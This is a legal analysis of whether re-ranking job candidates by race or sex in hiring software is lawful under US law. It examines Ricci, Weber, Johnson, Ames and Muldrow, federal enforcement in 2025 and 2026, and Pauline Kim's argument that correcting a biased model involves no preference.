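An employer could reply that A4 has lost nothing the law protects, because a place on a shortlist is not a job. For years this defence would have been promising, because many federal courts dismissed Title VII claims over harms they considered minor.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) greatly weakened the argument that a discrimination claim requires significant harm. Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow had worked in the Intelligence Division of the St. Louis police since 2008. In 2017 a new commander asked to replace her with a man he thought was a better fit for "very dangerous" work, and the department moved her to a uniformed job. She kept her rank and pay but lost her FBI credentials, her take-home car and her regular weekday schedule. The lower courts ruled against her because they did not find these losses significant.

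No justice agreed with them. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that an employee who challenges a transfer must show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm need not be significant. To "discriminate against" someone is to treat that person worse, and Congress did not specify how much worse. Sperino argues in *When Is Discrimination Harmful?* (2025) that *Muldrow* could become one of the most important modern discrimination cases, because courts will have to decide when discrimination is harmful at all.

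*Muldrow* does not settle A4's case, because Muldrow already had a job with terms and conditions that the city could make worse, while A4 is only an applicant. Opponents can respond by citing section 703(a)(2), which expressly protects applicants' opportunities. They can also point out that if, as the employer argues, it makes no difference whether a candidate is fifth or sixth, the employer had little reason to move B2 up.

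The strength of the argument depends on which candidate makes it. A4 dropped from a place the recruiter sees to one the recruiter may never reach. A3 dropped from third to fourth but is still on the screen, so A3 would need evidence that recruiters contact the fourth person less often than the third. A5 dropped from sixth to seventh and was off the screen in both rankings. Under the .01 tie-break with a five-place screen, A4 drops only from fourth to fifth and stays on the screen. A platform that logs clicks could supply the evidence in each case, and that evidence may hurt the employer's case.

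### Plaintiffs from the majority group

Until 2025, A4 could have faced an extra obstacle in some parts of the country. A plaintiff without direct proof of discrimination usually begins by showing that she was qualified for an open job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. Several federal appeals courts also required plaintiffs from majority groups to produce "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was one of the unusual employers that discriminate against the majority.

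Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who had worked for Ohio's youth corrections agency since 2004, lost her case under that rule. In 2019 she applied for a management job, which went to a lesbian woman. Her supervisors then removed her from her post as program administrator, and she accepted a demotion with a large pay cut. A gay man took over her old job. The Supreme Court struck down the extra requirement in *Ames*, and Rieders Travis' *Civil Rights* reprints the core of Justice Jackson's opinion. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) highlights a passage that opponents of re-ranking like to cite, in which the Court quotes its earlier statement that Congress had banned discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority".

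The decision was narrower than some commentary suggested. Ames did not win her case, since the Court sent it back for the lower courts to apply the ordinary standard. The Legal Defense Fund's *Clarifying Misinformation* stresses that she had not challenged a diversity programme and that the majority opinion did not mention one. But Justice Thomas, in a concurrence that Justice Gorsuch joined, wrote that American employers "have long been obsessed" with diversity initiatives and that some of the largest had openly discriminated against majority groups, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Revives Straight Woman’s Job-Bias Lawsuit* reported.

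*Ames* matters to A4 mostly at the start of a lawsuit. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software works and may know only that someone with a weaker CV got an interview. Under *Ames*, A4 can start from that fact without also having to show background circumstances. Once A4's lawyers obtain the software's settings, they no longer need to infer what the employer did, because the group minimum is direct evidence of it.

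### The New Haven firefighters

The employer might admit that it moved A4 down because of group membership, but say it feared a disparate impact suit because the original list had a selection-rate ratio of 0.375. The Supreme Court dealt with almost this situation in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design them. The firm's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and sent questionnaires to most of the department's senior officers to find out what the jobs involved. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions for each written exam from approved manuals and gave candidates three months to study the manuals. For the oral exam they recruited 30 senior fire officers from outside the state, two-thirds of them minorities. The written exam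 counted for 60 percent of the total score and the oral for 40.

| Exam | Group | Completed | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% | – |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | – |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |

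All these ratios are well below four-fifths. The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers still on the list. With eight lieutenant vacancies, ten people were eligible for immediate promotion, and all ten were white. Nine people were eligible for the seven captain vacancies, of whom seven were white and two were Hispanic.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city's lawyer advised that a statistical disparity alone was enough to justify a remedy that took race into account. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic and did not yet know whether he had passed, told a public hearing that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 on materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. The city threw out the results, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have won promotion sued.

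The trial court sided with the city, reasoning that wanting to avoid a test with unequal results is not discriminatory intent, and that the city had treated everyone alike because nobody got promoted. The appeals court affirmed in one paragraph, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that, however good its aim, the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, which violates Title VII unless the employer has a valid defence.

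The justices then had to decide what would count as one. The firefighters argued that an employer may never intentionally discriminate to avoid a disparate impact, or at least may do so only if it is actually violating the disparate impact rules. Kennedy thought this would nearly stop voluntary compliance. The city argued that a good-faith belief should be enough. He rejected that too, because employers would drop sound tests at the first sign of disparate impact, creating a quota system in practice. The Court settled on a standard from its equal protection cases. Before an employer takes a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability, it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable if it did nothing.

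Everyone agreed that the racial gap in New Haven's exam results was large, but the majority found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the jobs or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. It added that if minority firefighters then sued over the results, the city could defend itself on the ground that discarding the results would have made it liable.

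An employer that re-ranks has a harder case than New Haven in one respect, because it cannot say it treated everyone alike. A1 and A2 keep their places while A4 loses one. A gap too large to blame on chance would not be enough to justify re-ranking. The employer would also need evidence against its own model, so a vendor's study showing that the scores predict job performance would weaken its case. Evidence that the model penalises career gaps with no bearing on performance would help. Even then, opponents can ask why the employer didn't just remove career gaps from the model, since the majority required the race-based step to be necessary to avoid a violation.

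The employer's strongest argument for distinguishing *Ricci* is that the firefighters had spent months preparing for a test with published rules, whereas A4 uploaded a CV and may not know that a score exists. The majority mentioned the firefighters' "legitimate expectations", and some scholars read *Ricci* as a rule about taking away results that people have already earned. Opponents of re-ranking answer that section 703(a) protects any individual, including one who made no effort.

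Two passages in *Ricci* also limit the opponents' case. The majority did not question efforts to ensure that all groups have a fair opportunity to apply, which covers most wider recruitment, although section 704 of the Act forbids advertisements that state a preference for one race or sex, except where a job truly requires a particular sex. The majority also said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before it uses a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. New Haven's consultants had deliberately surveyed extra minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates, and the majority described this without criticism. This gives some protection to model replacement, at least if the developer finishes before anyone applies.

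### Race discrimination in contracts

If the groups are racial, A4 can also sue under section 1981, a Reconstruction-era law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Despite that wording, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that the law protects white people too. It does not cover sex discrimination. Section 1981 plaintiffs can go straight to court, without first filing a charge with the EEOC as Title VII requires.

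The best-known recent case is the Eleventh Circuit's *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (2024). Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, ran a contest open only to small businesses at least 51 percent owned by black women. Winners received $20,000 and mentoring. The Alliance, a membership group that opposes racial preferences, sued on behalf of three business owners who were not black women. Two of the three judges ruled that the contest probably violated section 1981 and ordered the lower court to block it while the case continued. The third judge dissented because she did not think the owners had shown a real injury.

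Fearless Fund argued that its contest was a lawful remedial programme under *Weber* and *Johnson*. The majority assumed that those precedents could apply to such a contest, but they do not allow an "absolute bar" to other groups, and non-black owners could not enter at all. Re-ranking, by contrast, shuts nobody in group A out of the ten-candidate list, and A candidates still hold three of the top five places, so the ruling does not decide A4's case. In a footnote, the majority left open whether *Johnson* is still good law after SFFA or whether courts should apply strict scrutiny instead, which would make re-ranking much harder to defend.

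The Eleventh Circuit also relied on an older rule that a bidder for a contract has enough injury to sue if it is "able and ready" to bid and shows that a discriminatory policy prevents it from competing on an equal basis. By analogy, A4 could sue without proving that A4 would have got the job. Winning under section 1981 is harder. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the plaintiff must prove that the loss would not have happened but for race, so section 703(m)'s easier test is not available. A4 can easily prove that race made the difference to A4's place on the screen, but not to who got the job, and it is unclear which of these a court would require.

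### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

On March 19, 2025, the EEOC and the Justice Department issued a one-page document for workers, *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work*. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) It lists selection for interviews and "placement on candidate slates" among the decisions that an employer must not base on race or sex, even in part. A slate is the list of people an employer will interview, so the top five candidates in a re-ranked list are a slate if the recruiter interviews all five. A longer companion document, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, adds that in the EEOC's view "there is no such thing as 'reverse' discrimination". Neither document makes new law. Paretti, a lawyer at the firm Littler, explains that the head of the EEOC can issue technical assistance like this alone, whereas formal guidance needs a majority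 vote of the commissioners.

Attorney General Pam Bondi gave more detail that July in the Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025). Goldstein, in *Department of Justice Offers Further Guidance Regarding Unlawful Discrimination and DEI*, quotes her examples of unlawful practices. One is a research institute's requirement that every interview slate include at least two candidates from under-represented minorities. The group minimum imposes the same requirement on the top five places. Bondi also objects to requiring a certain percentage of finalists from "diverse" backgrounds, and to using race or sex as a tie-break when awarding contracts. Her memo is addressed to recipients of federal money, but she urges all employers to review it. Goldstein stresses that the memo is the administration's interpretation, which courts do not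 have to accept.

The memo goes further than *Ricci* in restricting methods that sort candidates without using their race or sex. The law firm Pillsbury highlights a passage that treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an institution adopts them to help or hurt people of a particular race or sex. That rule could cover model replacement, as well as advertising in certain districts to attract more minority applicants. This is the least convincing part of the administration's case, because Section 703(k) makes an employer liable for refusing a workable alternative with less disparate impact, and an employer can hardly choose such an alternative without looking at its effect on each group.

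For firms with federal contracts or grants, the financial risk under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, may matter more than any single applicant's claim. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, announced in May 2025 and described in McGuireWoods' *DOJ Issues Guidance to Recipients of Federal Funding*, relies on this law. The theory is that a firm makes a false claim if it takes federal money and certifies that it obeys discrimination law while running an unlawful diversity programme. A separate Justice Department memo, *Implementation of Executive Orders 14151 and 14173*, tells federal agencies not to require or encourage their contractors to prefer candidates by race or sex.

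The EEOC has also gone to court for records. In late September 2026 it asked a federal judge to enforce a June subpoena against Harvard over the hiring of professors. The Harvard Crimson's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Sues Harvard for Diversity-Related Hiring Records* (2026) reports that the investigation began with an April 2025 charge that the university had discriminated against white, male, Asian and straight applicants. The agency's lawyers call the documents they have received "partial" and "piecemeal". Ward (2026), in *EEOC sues for documents from law firm internship program*, reports that in November the EEOC sued Sponsors for Educational Opportunity, a non-profit that helps place students in internships, for documents about its law firm programme. Covert (2026), in *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims*, reports that investigators are closing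 other workers' claims quickly to make time for the kinds of cases the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, most wants to find.

Both of these suits are disputes over documents, and no court has yet decided in either whether anyone discriminated. Neither suit challenges a ranking algorithm, the one-page EEOC document does not mention software, and Bondi's slate example involves a hiring policy that people apply. But the agencies' argument would extend with little change to a group minimum.

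## The US defence of re-ranking as voluntary affirmative action

An employer can admit that its software used race or sex to reorder a list of candidates and still argue that Title VII allowed this. The argument relies on two Supreme Court decisions, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which let employers prefer members of a group that was nearly absent from a type of job. Few re-ranking systems would qualify as they usually run, because the defence depends on who already holds the job, but the software uses data only about applicants. The Justice Department wants the courts to stop accepting the defence altogether.

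### Training places at a Louisiana plant

In 1974 only 5 of the 273 skilled craft workers at Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, were Black, although Black people made up about 39 percent of the local workforce. Kaiser had hired craft workers from outside the plant and required experience, which few Black workers had because craft unions had long excluded them. That year Kaiser and the steelworkers' union agreed to train the plant's own production workers instead. Half the training places would go to Black workers until their share of the craft jobs matched their share of the local workforce. In the first year the plant took seven Black and six white trainees, chosen by seniority within each group. Brian Weber, a white production worker, was rejected although he had more seniority than some of the Black trainees.

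Weber lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to two. Justice Brennan conceded that the wording of Title VII gave Weber's argument some force. But he thought that Congress, having written the law to open jobs to Black workers, could not have meant it to forbid private efforts to do the same. He set no general test for such plans, but found Kaiser's acceptable because no white worker lost a job under it, half the training places were open to white workers, and it would end once the Black share of the plant's craft workers roughly matched that of the local labour force.

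A plan can be temporary in the Court's sense and still last longer than most recruitment software stays in use. To reach the 39 percent at which its plan would end, Kaiser needed about 106 Black workers in its 273 craft jobs, 101 more than it had. At seven a year, that would take more than 14 years, even if no Black craft worker left and the number of jobs stayed the same.

### A dispatcher's job in California

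In 1978 the Transportation Agency of Santa Clara County, California, had 238 skilled craft jobs, none of them held by women. Women made up 36.4 percent of the area's labour market. The Agency adopted a plan with the long-term aim of a workforce that resembled the local one. The plan set yearly goals that took account of vacancies and of how many women had the right skills, but it reserved no jobs for women.

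A road dispatcher's job opened in December 1979. Seven of the twelve applicants scored above 70 in an interview, and the Agency's director could appoint any of those seven. Paul Johnson tied for second place with 75, and Diane Joyce came next with 73. Three supervisors interviewed them again and recommended Johnson, but the director chose Joyce. He testified that he had considered both candidates' qualifications, scores and background, along with affirmative action.

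The trial judge found that Johnson was better qualified and that Joyce's sex was the deciding factor. The Supreme Court still ruled for the Agency, six to three. Brennan, again writing for the majority, held that an employer could justify its plan by showing an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job, without showing that it had itself discriminated. Johnson had no settled right to a job that could have gone to any of seven people, and he kept his existing post, pay and seniority. The Court also placed the burden on Johnson to prove that the plan was invalid.

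Courts have drawn three conditions from the two cases. The plan must respond to a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job. It must not unnecessarily harm people outside the favoured group. It must also be temporary and aim to attain a balanced workforce, not to maintain one.

### Diversity as the only reason

In 1989 the school board of Piscataway, New Jersey, had to cut one teacher from its high school's business department. Sharon Taxman, who was white, and Debra Williams, who was Black, had started on the same day, and the board rated them equally. The board had settled earlier ties by drawing lots, but this time it laid off Taxman and kept Williams, the department's only Black teacher, because it wanted a diverse staff.

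In *Taxman v. Board of Education of Piscataway* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that an affirmative action plan under Title VII must have a remedial purpose, and that diversity alone is not one. The school board had not claimed to be making up for past discrimination, and Black teachers were not under-represented in the district. The court also objected that the board's policy had no goals or end point and that losing a job was too heavy a burden. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled in 1997, so the ruling binds only courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

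Under *Taxman*, even a measure as mild as a tie-break can be unlawful. The board used race only to choose between two people it considered equal, and it still lost. An employer that puts B2 ahead of A5 to get a mixed team has the same problem, although a lower place on a list is a much smaller loss than Taxman's.

### Which workforce supplies the imbalance

The courts compare the people who hold a type of job at the employer with the people in the local labour market who could do it. They use the general labour force for work that most people can learn, but under *Johnson*, they use people with the relevant skills for skilled work. Both groups differ from the applicants for one vacancy and from everyone who matches a recruiter's search, the group LinkedIn's system can use to set its targets.

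Suppose the employer with the ten-candidate list has 50 engineers, 20 of them from group B, and B makes up 30 percent of qualified engineers nearby. The employer has no shortage of B engineers, so it has no basis for an affirmative action plan, however lopsided the list is. If only 2 of the 50 are from group B, the group is clearly underrepresented. But the relevant figure is B's 30 percent share of qualified engineers nearby, and the group minimum in the example uses B's 40 percent share of applicants.

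With a minimum of 0.3k rounded down, the software must place at least one B candidate in the first four and at least two in the first seven. The top five are then A1, A2, A3, B1 and A4, the same people the scores alone would have chosen. An employer that used 40 percent would have removed A4 from the screen to meet a target that neither *Weber* nor *Johnson* supports.

The job must also have a history of segregation. An employer can easily argue this for women in the skilled trades, but would find it hard to argue for women in human resources. If the job barely existed ten years ago, the employer would have to argue that the job's imbalance came from an older occupation. A company that uses the same re-ranking setting for every vacancy ignores these differences.

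### Who is harmed, and how much

A group minimum is less severe than Kaiser's plan in most ways. Group A candidates keep three of the five places on the screen, and A4 loses a recruiter's attention, while Weber lost a training place. An employer can also cite *Weber* against the objection that a group minimum is a quota, because the Court allowed Kaiser to reserve exactly half its places by race under Title VII, although it had rejected a medical school's reserved places the year before.

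The defence is weakest on candidate quality. Everyone the Santa Clara director could choose from had passed the interview, but a group minimum moves up the next candidate in group B, however low their score. An employer could reduce the problem by moving up only candidates above a fixed score. With a cutoff of .80, B1 and B2 could move up but B3 and B4 could not.

Adding .05 to B's scores takes the same place from A4, so the burden on this list is the same. The separate statute on test scores may forbid the adjustment even if the plan is otherwise valid.

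Of the three methods that sort by group, the narrow tie-break has the strongest case. Joyce scored two points below Johnson, and the tie-break likewise acts only on small gaps. A4 loses the place at a margin of .04, and an employer using that margin would need evidence that its scores cannot distinguish between people that far apart. Even then, the director in *Johnson* considered two whole records and treated sex as one factor, whereas the software decides every near-tie by group membership.

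Model replacement and wider recruitment may not need this defence, since neither uses a candidate's group to sort the list. If a court decided that choosing a model for its smaller racial gap was a racial decision, the employer could defend the choice under *Weber* and *Johnson*. The burden on A4 would be light, because the software would score A4 by the same formula as everyone else.

### When the rule has to stop

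The end point in *Weber* was a balance among the people doing the job, not among the candidates on a list. With 50 engineers and a 30 percent benchmark, the employer should turn the rule off for engineering jobs when it has 15 B engineers. Ranking software does not normally have access to that count, so someone must connect it to staff records or check them by hand.

The law is less clear on what the employer may do if two of the 15 then leave. A rule that turns back on whenever the share drops below 30 percent maintains a balance, and Brennan stressed that Kaiser's plan would not do that. Turning the rule off permanently is safer, even if the imbalance returns.

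In *Johnson*, the Court accepted a plan with no stated end date, partly because the Agency had reserved no jobs. It suggested that a plan that sets aside a number of positions may need an explicit promise that it is temporary. A group minimum does this, so an employer should give it an expiry date. Bonuses and tie-breaks also need to be reviewed against the workforce, because a fixed bonus or margin doesn't adjust as the workforce changes. Wider recruitment can continue indefinitely, and a developer who replaces a model once has no continuing measure to end, but one who retrains it every year to hit the same group share is maintaining a balance.

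### Whether a vendor's default is a plan

Kaiser negotiated its plan with a union, and the Santa Clara agency adopted its own after studying its workforce. An employer that buys software with re-ranking already switched on has done neither, and may not know that the feature exists. It would struggle to persuade a court that it was responding to an imbalance it had never measured.

But the employer can use a vendor's algorithm. Kaiser's agreement covered 15 plants and set a separate goal for each based on the local workforce. Similarly, a vendor could supply a re-ranking tool that stays off until the customer creates its own plan by entering the job, the makeup of its current staff, the underrepresented group's share of qualified local workers and an end date. The vendor could not use an imbalance in its own staff to justify reordering candidates for a customer's jobs.

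The timing of the re-ranking decision also matters. In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), a case about New York City school custodians, the Second Circuit said that an employer may have an affirmative action plan if it sets up a hiring procedure in advance to widen opportunity. If it instead throws out the results of an existing procedure because of who scored highest, it must meet the stricter standard that the Supreme Court applied to New Haven's firefighter exams. Re-ranking doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the software changes the order after scoring everyone but follows a rule that can predate the first application. An employer that announces the rule in advance is in a much better position than a recruiter who turns the feature on after seeing four A names at the top.

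### Race-aware models and fixed weights

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) considers models that use race directly, for instance by weighting the same qualification differently for different groups. Bent notes that hiding race from a model does not make it fair, so computer scientists increasingly prefer to give the model that information and constrain its results. He concludes that the law leaves some room for this. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) summarises him as finding that the most plausible justification is an employer's voluntary affirmative action plan.

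It seems that a private employer could defend re-ranking as voluntary affirmative action, as long as *Weber* and *Johnson* stand. Neither decision requires a human to make the choice, and Kaiser's seniority lists in *Weber* were about as mechanical as an algorithm. However, Bent shows only that a developer may need race data to build a fair model, not that a particular employer has an imbalance in its workforce. A model that a vendor trains once for hundreds of customers cannot reflect each customer's workforce. No court appears to have applied either precedent to ranking software.

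Public employers, Ho and Xiang's main subject, also have to satisfy the Constitution, which *Johnson* did not address. Ho and Xiang argue that the admissions cases rule out most technical fixes because those cases ban fixed weights for race. They say that calling race one factor among hundreds does not help, since Michigan's points system also had many other factors. They also cite a 2007 case in which the Court struck down Seattle's use of race as a tie-break for places at popular schools. A city that used a racial tie-break for jobs would therefore have trouble defending it, even at .01.

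They rely instead on a separate set of cases about government contracts, which allow a public body to use explicit, numerical preferences to remedy discrimination that it caused itself. The body needs strong evidence, and the remedy must match its share of the blame. Suppose a police department finds that its model scores B candidates .05 too low, and can trace half of that to its own past refusals to hire them. On this reasoning, it could add .025 to their scores. B1 would rise to .875 and B2 to .845, which puts B1 fourth and leaves A4 in fifth place. Adding the full .05 would have put B2 on the screen instead of A4, so A4's place depends on how much of the gap the department caused, which is very hard to measure.

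Ho and Xiang's claim about fixed weights has become stronger since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected Harvard's looser use of race as well. Their alternative has become narrower because the Court still accepts remedies for past discrimination, but only for specific, identified instances that broke the law. In *Ultima Services v. Department of Agriculture* (2023), a federal court in Tennessee stopped the government from presuming, when awarding some contracts to small firms, that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged. In 2024, a Kentucky court granted two companies an order blocking a similar presumption in transport contracts.

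Those presumptions covered whole groups across the country, with no attempt to measure what any one agency had done, so the rulings do not refute Ho and Xiang's argument. But they suggest that a statistical estimate of the department's share of a gap may not be enough without records of refusals. The approach also has a practical drawback, because a department that documents its own discrimination gives evidence to everyone it rejected.

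### The end of the EEOC's guidelines

From 1979 the EEOC had guidelines for designing affirmative action plans. Under them, an employer had to analyse its own practices, establish a reasonable basis for acting, and then take reasonable action, which could include goals and timetables based on race or sex. Paretti and Goldstein (2026), in *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action*, add that a plan had to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored. Under section 713(b) of Title VII, an employer that relied in good faith on written EEOC guidance has a defence even if the guidance turns out to be wrong.

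The EEOC's commissioners voted on June 29, 2026 to rescind the guidelines and a related section of the agency's compliance manual. The EEOC said in its announcement that the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII. The rescission took effect on July 6, without a public comment period. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, employers can still use the good-faith defence for what they did before the rescission. A company with a written, dated plan that followed the guidelines could therefore raise the defence for a list it re-ranked in May 2026, but not for one it re-ranked in August.

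How much employers lost is debatable. In *Scott Condemns Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidance* (2026), Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education and labour committee, said the rule had given employers clear guidance for nearly 50 years. The EEOC replied in effect that hardly anyone had used it, because it could find no court decision that protected an employer under the guidelines. The absence of such decisions could also mean that employers who followed the guidelines rarely ended up in court. For re-ranking, the loss is probably small, because few employers that use it would have had the written analysis the defence required.

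Three weeks before the vote, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch from within the Justice Department, laid the legal groundwork in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office mostly discusses disparate impact, but it also objects that the affirmative action guidelines let employers respond to discrimination by other people, allowed preferences where no violation had occurred, and set no end date for goals and timetables. It concludes that the guidelines violated the Constitution as well as Title VII because a federal agency was encouraging these preferences.

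The office is more cautious about *Weber* in its opinion. It writes that "some might argue" that the Court decided the case when it paid too little attention to statutory text, that *Weber* conflicts with the logic of *Ames*, and that later decisions on racial preferences have fatally undercut it. The office doesn't adopt these arguments outright. It relies on the narrower point that race-based decisions are permissible only to remedy specific past discrimination, a rule it takes from *Callais*, a constitutional case. That rule is a stronger objection to the guidelines than to *Weber*, because Kaiser was a private company acting on its own initiative. There is also less federal encouragement to object to now that the guidelines are gone.

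### The request to abandon *Weber* and *Johnson*

The Justice Department had already gone further in court when it sued Minnesota on January 14, 2026 over the state's affirmative action programme for its own employees. The law firm Venable (2026) understands the department to be arguing that the exception created by *Weber* and *Johnson* no longer applies at all. In *United States of America v. State of Minnesota* (2026), the department's lawyers contrast *Weber*'s appeal to the "spirit" of Title VII with the Court's later insistence that only the written words are law.

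One of the policies in the case is close to a group minimum. It applies when Minnesota's Department of Human Services has too few members of a protected group in a type of job. If the interview pool includes at least three people from under-represented groups, the hiring supervisor must offer interviews to at least three of them. Supervisors also need approval before they offer the job to anyone else. If the department applied the interview rule to the ten-candidate list, treated group B as under-represented and held only five interviews, it would interview A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3. A3 and A4 would lose their places, one of them to a candidate who scored .74. The department could avoid this by interviewing seven people.

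The Justice Department also argues that the state would lose even under *Weber* and *Johnson*, because the state has identified no past discrimination and only compares its workforce with the labour market. *Johnson* is strong authority against that argument, since the Santa Clara agency made the same sort of comparison and did not have to prove its own discrimination. But Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where the appeals court wrote in 2009 that a plan is valid if it is remedial and narrowly tailored to past discrimination. The complaint's objection that Minnesota applies one system to every agency is stronger, since many of the jobs covered may have no history of segregation.

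Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026) reports that on September 1 the department asked to turn the case into a challenge to the policy as written. The department now wants the court to declare that the policy violates Title VII and permanently ban its enforcement. This change could bring a ruling on the law sooner, because the judges would need little evidence about individual hires.

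In another Minnesota case, a federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit over a Minneapolis school policy that favoured teachers from under-represented groups in layoffs, but expressed "grave doubts" about the policy's legality, according to The New York Sun's *Federal Judge Dismisses Case Against Minneapolis Public Schools* (2026). The dismissal therefore gives employers little reassurance. A layoff policy would in any case be harder to defend than a shortlist, because Brennan approved Kaiser's plan partly on the ground that nobody lost a job.

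For now, *Weber* and *Johnson* bind every lower court on the meaning of Title VII. Their defenders can also point out that when Congress rewrote much of the statute in 1991, it left both cases standing and provided that its amendments did not affect affirmative action "in accordance with the law". The phrase leaves open which plans are lawful, but Congress wrote it four years after *Johnson*, when the decision was well known.

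The Minnesota case could reach the Supreme Court unusually quickly. The Justice Department asked for a three-judge panel, and under Title VII a party can appeal such a panel's final judgment directly to the Supreme Court. The justices could then overrule both precedents, or rule against Minnesota because its programme is too broad and leave the defence in place for private employers.

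## The US argument that correcting a biased ranking is not a preference

An employer that relies on *Weber* and *Johnson* admits that it preferred some candidates because of race or sex, and then has to justify the preference. The law professor Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), thinks this admission often concedes too much. Bent assumes that a developer who takes race into account to correct a model has discriminated and needs a justification, as do Ho and Xiang. Kim first asks whether the correction discriminates against anyone, and she concludes that many corrections do not.

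An employer with no shortage of B engineers has no basis for an affirmative action plan. If Kim is right, the employer can still repair a model that wrongly marks down B candidates, and a city that did the same would avoid strict scrutiny.

### Knowing about race and deciding by it

Kim starts with the many ways employers and governments lawfully use racial information. The census collects it, and health agencies study it to decide where to put clinics. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man lost a job to a woman after the employer advertised nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against him, reasoning that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people is not a harm that discrimination law recognises.

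Constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In 2007, the Supreme Court struck down Seattle's use of race as a tie-breaker in assigning school places. Justice Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote, wrote separately that school boards could still consider the racial makeup of neighbourhoods when drawing attendance zones. He thought strict scrutiny was unlikely to apply because such measures do not sort individual pupils by race. On this view, a developer who tests a model for racial gaps is aware of race but has not yet decided anything about A4.

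### The first ranking as one of many

A4's complaint depends on A4 having been entitled to fourth place. Kim replies that a ranking depends on many human choices, such as what counts as a good employee, which records to train on, how to handle missing entries and which type of model to use. It also depends on chance. She cites experiments in which removing one person from the training data often changed the prediction for somebody else. Even with the same data and method, a different random draw of training cases can change who succeeds. An equally accurate model might have ranked A4 sixth even if nobody had considered group membership.

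This also affects how a court should look for causation. Under the *Bostock* test, a court asks whether the result would change if only the candidate's group were different. Kim considers this the wrong test for software, because people make the relevant decisions. She would compare the actual result with what would have happened if the designers had not taken race into account. Often nobody can tell what would have happened, because the designers could have built any of several models.

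Kim's argument is more convincing for an employer's first model than for a replacement. If the employer has used the old model for two years, A4's lawyer can run it again and show A4 in fourth place. Kim can still answer that applicants have no right to an employer's old criteria, but she can't say that there is nothing to compare the new ranking with.

### Taking out an error

Suppose supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, and a model learned from those ratings. Kim argues that removing the ratings does not discriminate against white applicants. Some of them would have done better under the old model, but she says they were never entitled to an unfair advantage. She makes a similar argument about changing what a model predicts. One health-care model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients,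 who received less care at the same level of illness. Predicting chronic conditions instead greatly reduced this disparity, and the model predicted about as well as before.

Kim finds support in a little-noticed footnote by Justice Powell in *Bakke*. Powell wrote that if a university considered race only to correct proven errors in its forecasts of how applicants would do in their studies, one could argue that this involved "no 'preference' at all". This is exactly Kim's position, but the footnote is weak authority because it is tentative and Powell wrote it for himself alone.

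On the ten-candidate list, suppose the model subtracts .05 for a career gap that has no bearing on the job, and that A5 and B2 both have such gaps. Without the deduction, A5 rises to .88 and B2 to .87. The top five are now A1, A2, A3, A5 and B2, with A3 and A5 tied. A4 drops to sixth, and B1 drops from fifth to seventh. These changes support Kim's point that a repair can help and hurt people in both groups. The screen still shows four A candidates and one B candidate, so the ratio of selection rates is still 0.375, and the repair would not satisfy an employer that wanted two B candidates on the screen.

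### *Ricci* as a case about reliance

The obvious precedent against Kim is *Ricci*, in which New Haven lost after discarding the results of a promotion exam because of a racial gap in them. She thinks the city lost because the firefighters had relied on its announcement that it would promote people by exam results. Future applicants have no such claim on an employer's current procedure, so the employer can change it for later vacancies, even if the reason is a racial gap. Recruitment software mostly scores existing records, and few people prepare for it as they would for an exam. Kim therefore thinks *Ricci* has little relevance to most changes of model.

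The majority in *Ricci* accepted efforts to design a fair test before anyone takes it, which supports Kim's reading. But Justice Kennedy's opinion first found that the city had acted because of race, and discussed the firefighters' expectations later. Their reliance may show only how much the city's decision hurt them, rather than being required for a violation. Title VII does not mention reliance. Kim's reading is plausible, but a court could follow *Ricci* without adopting it.

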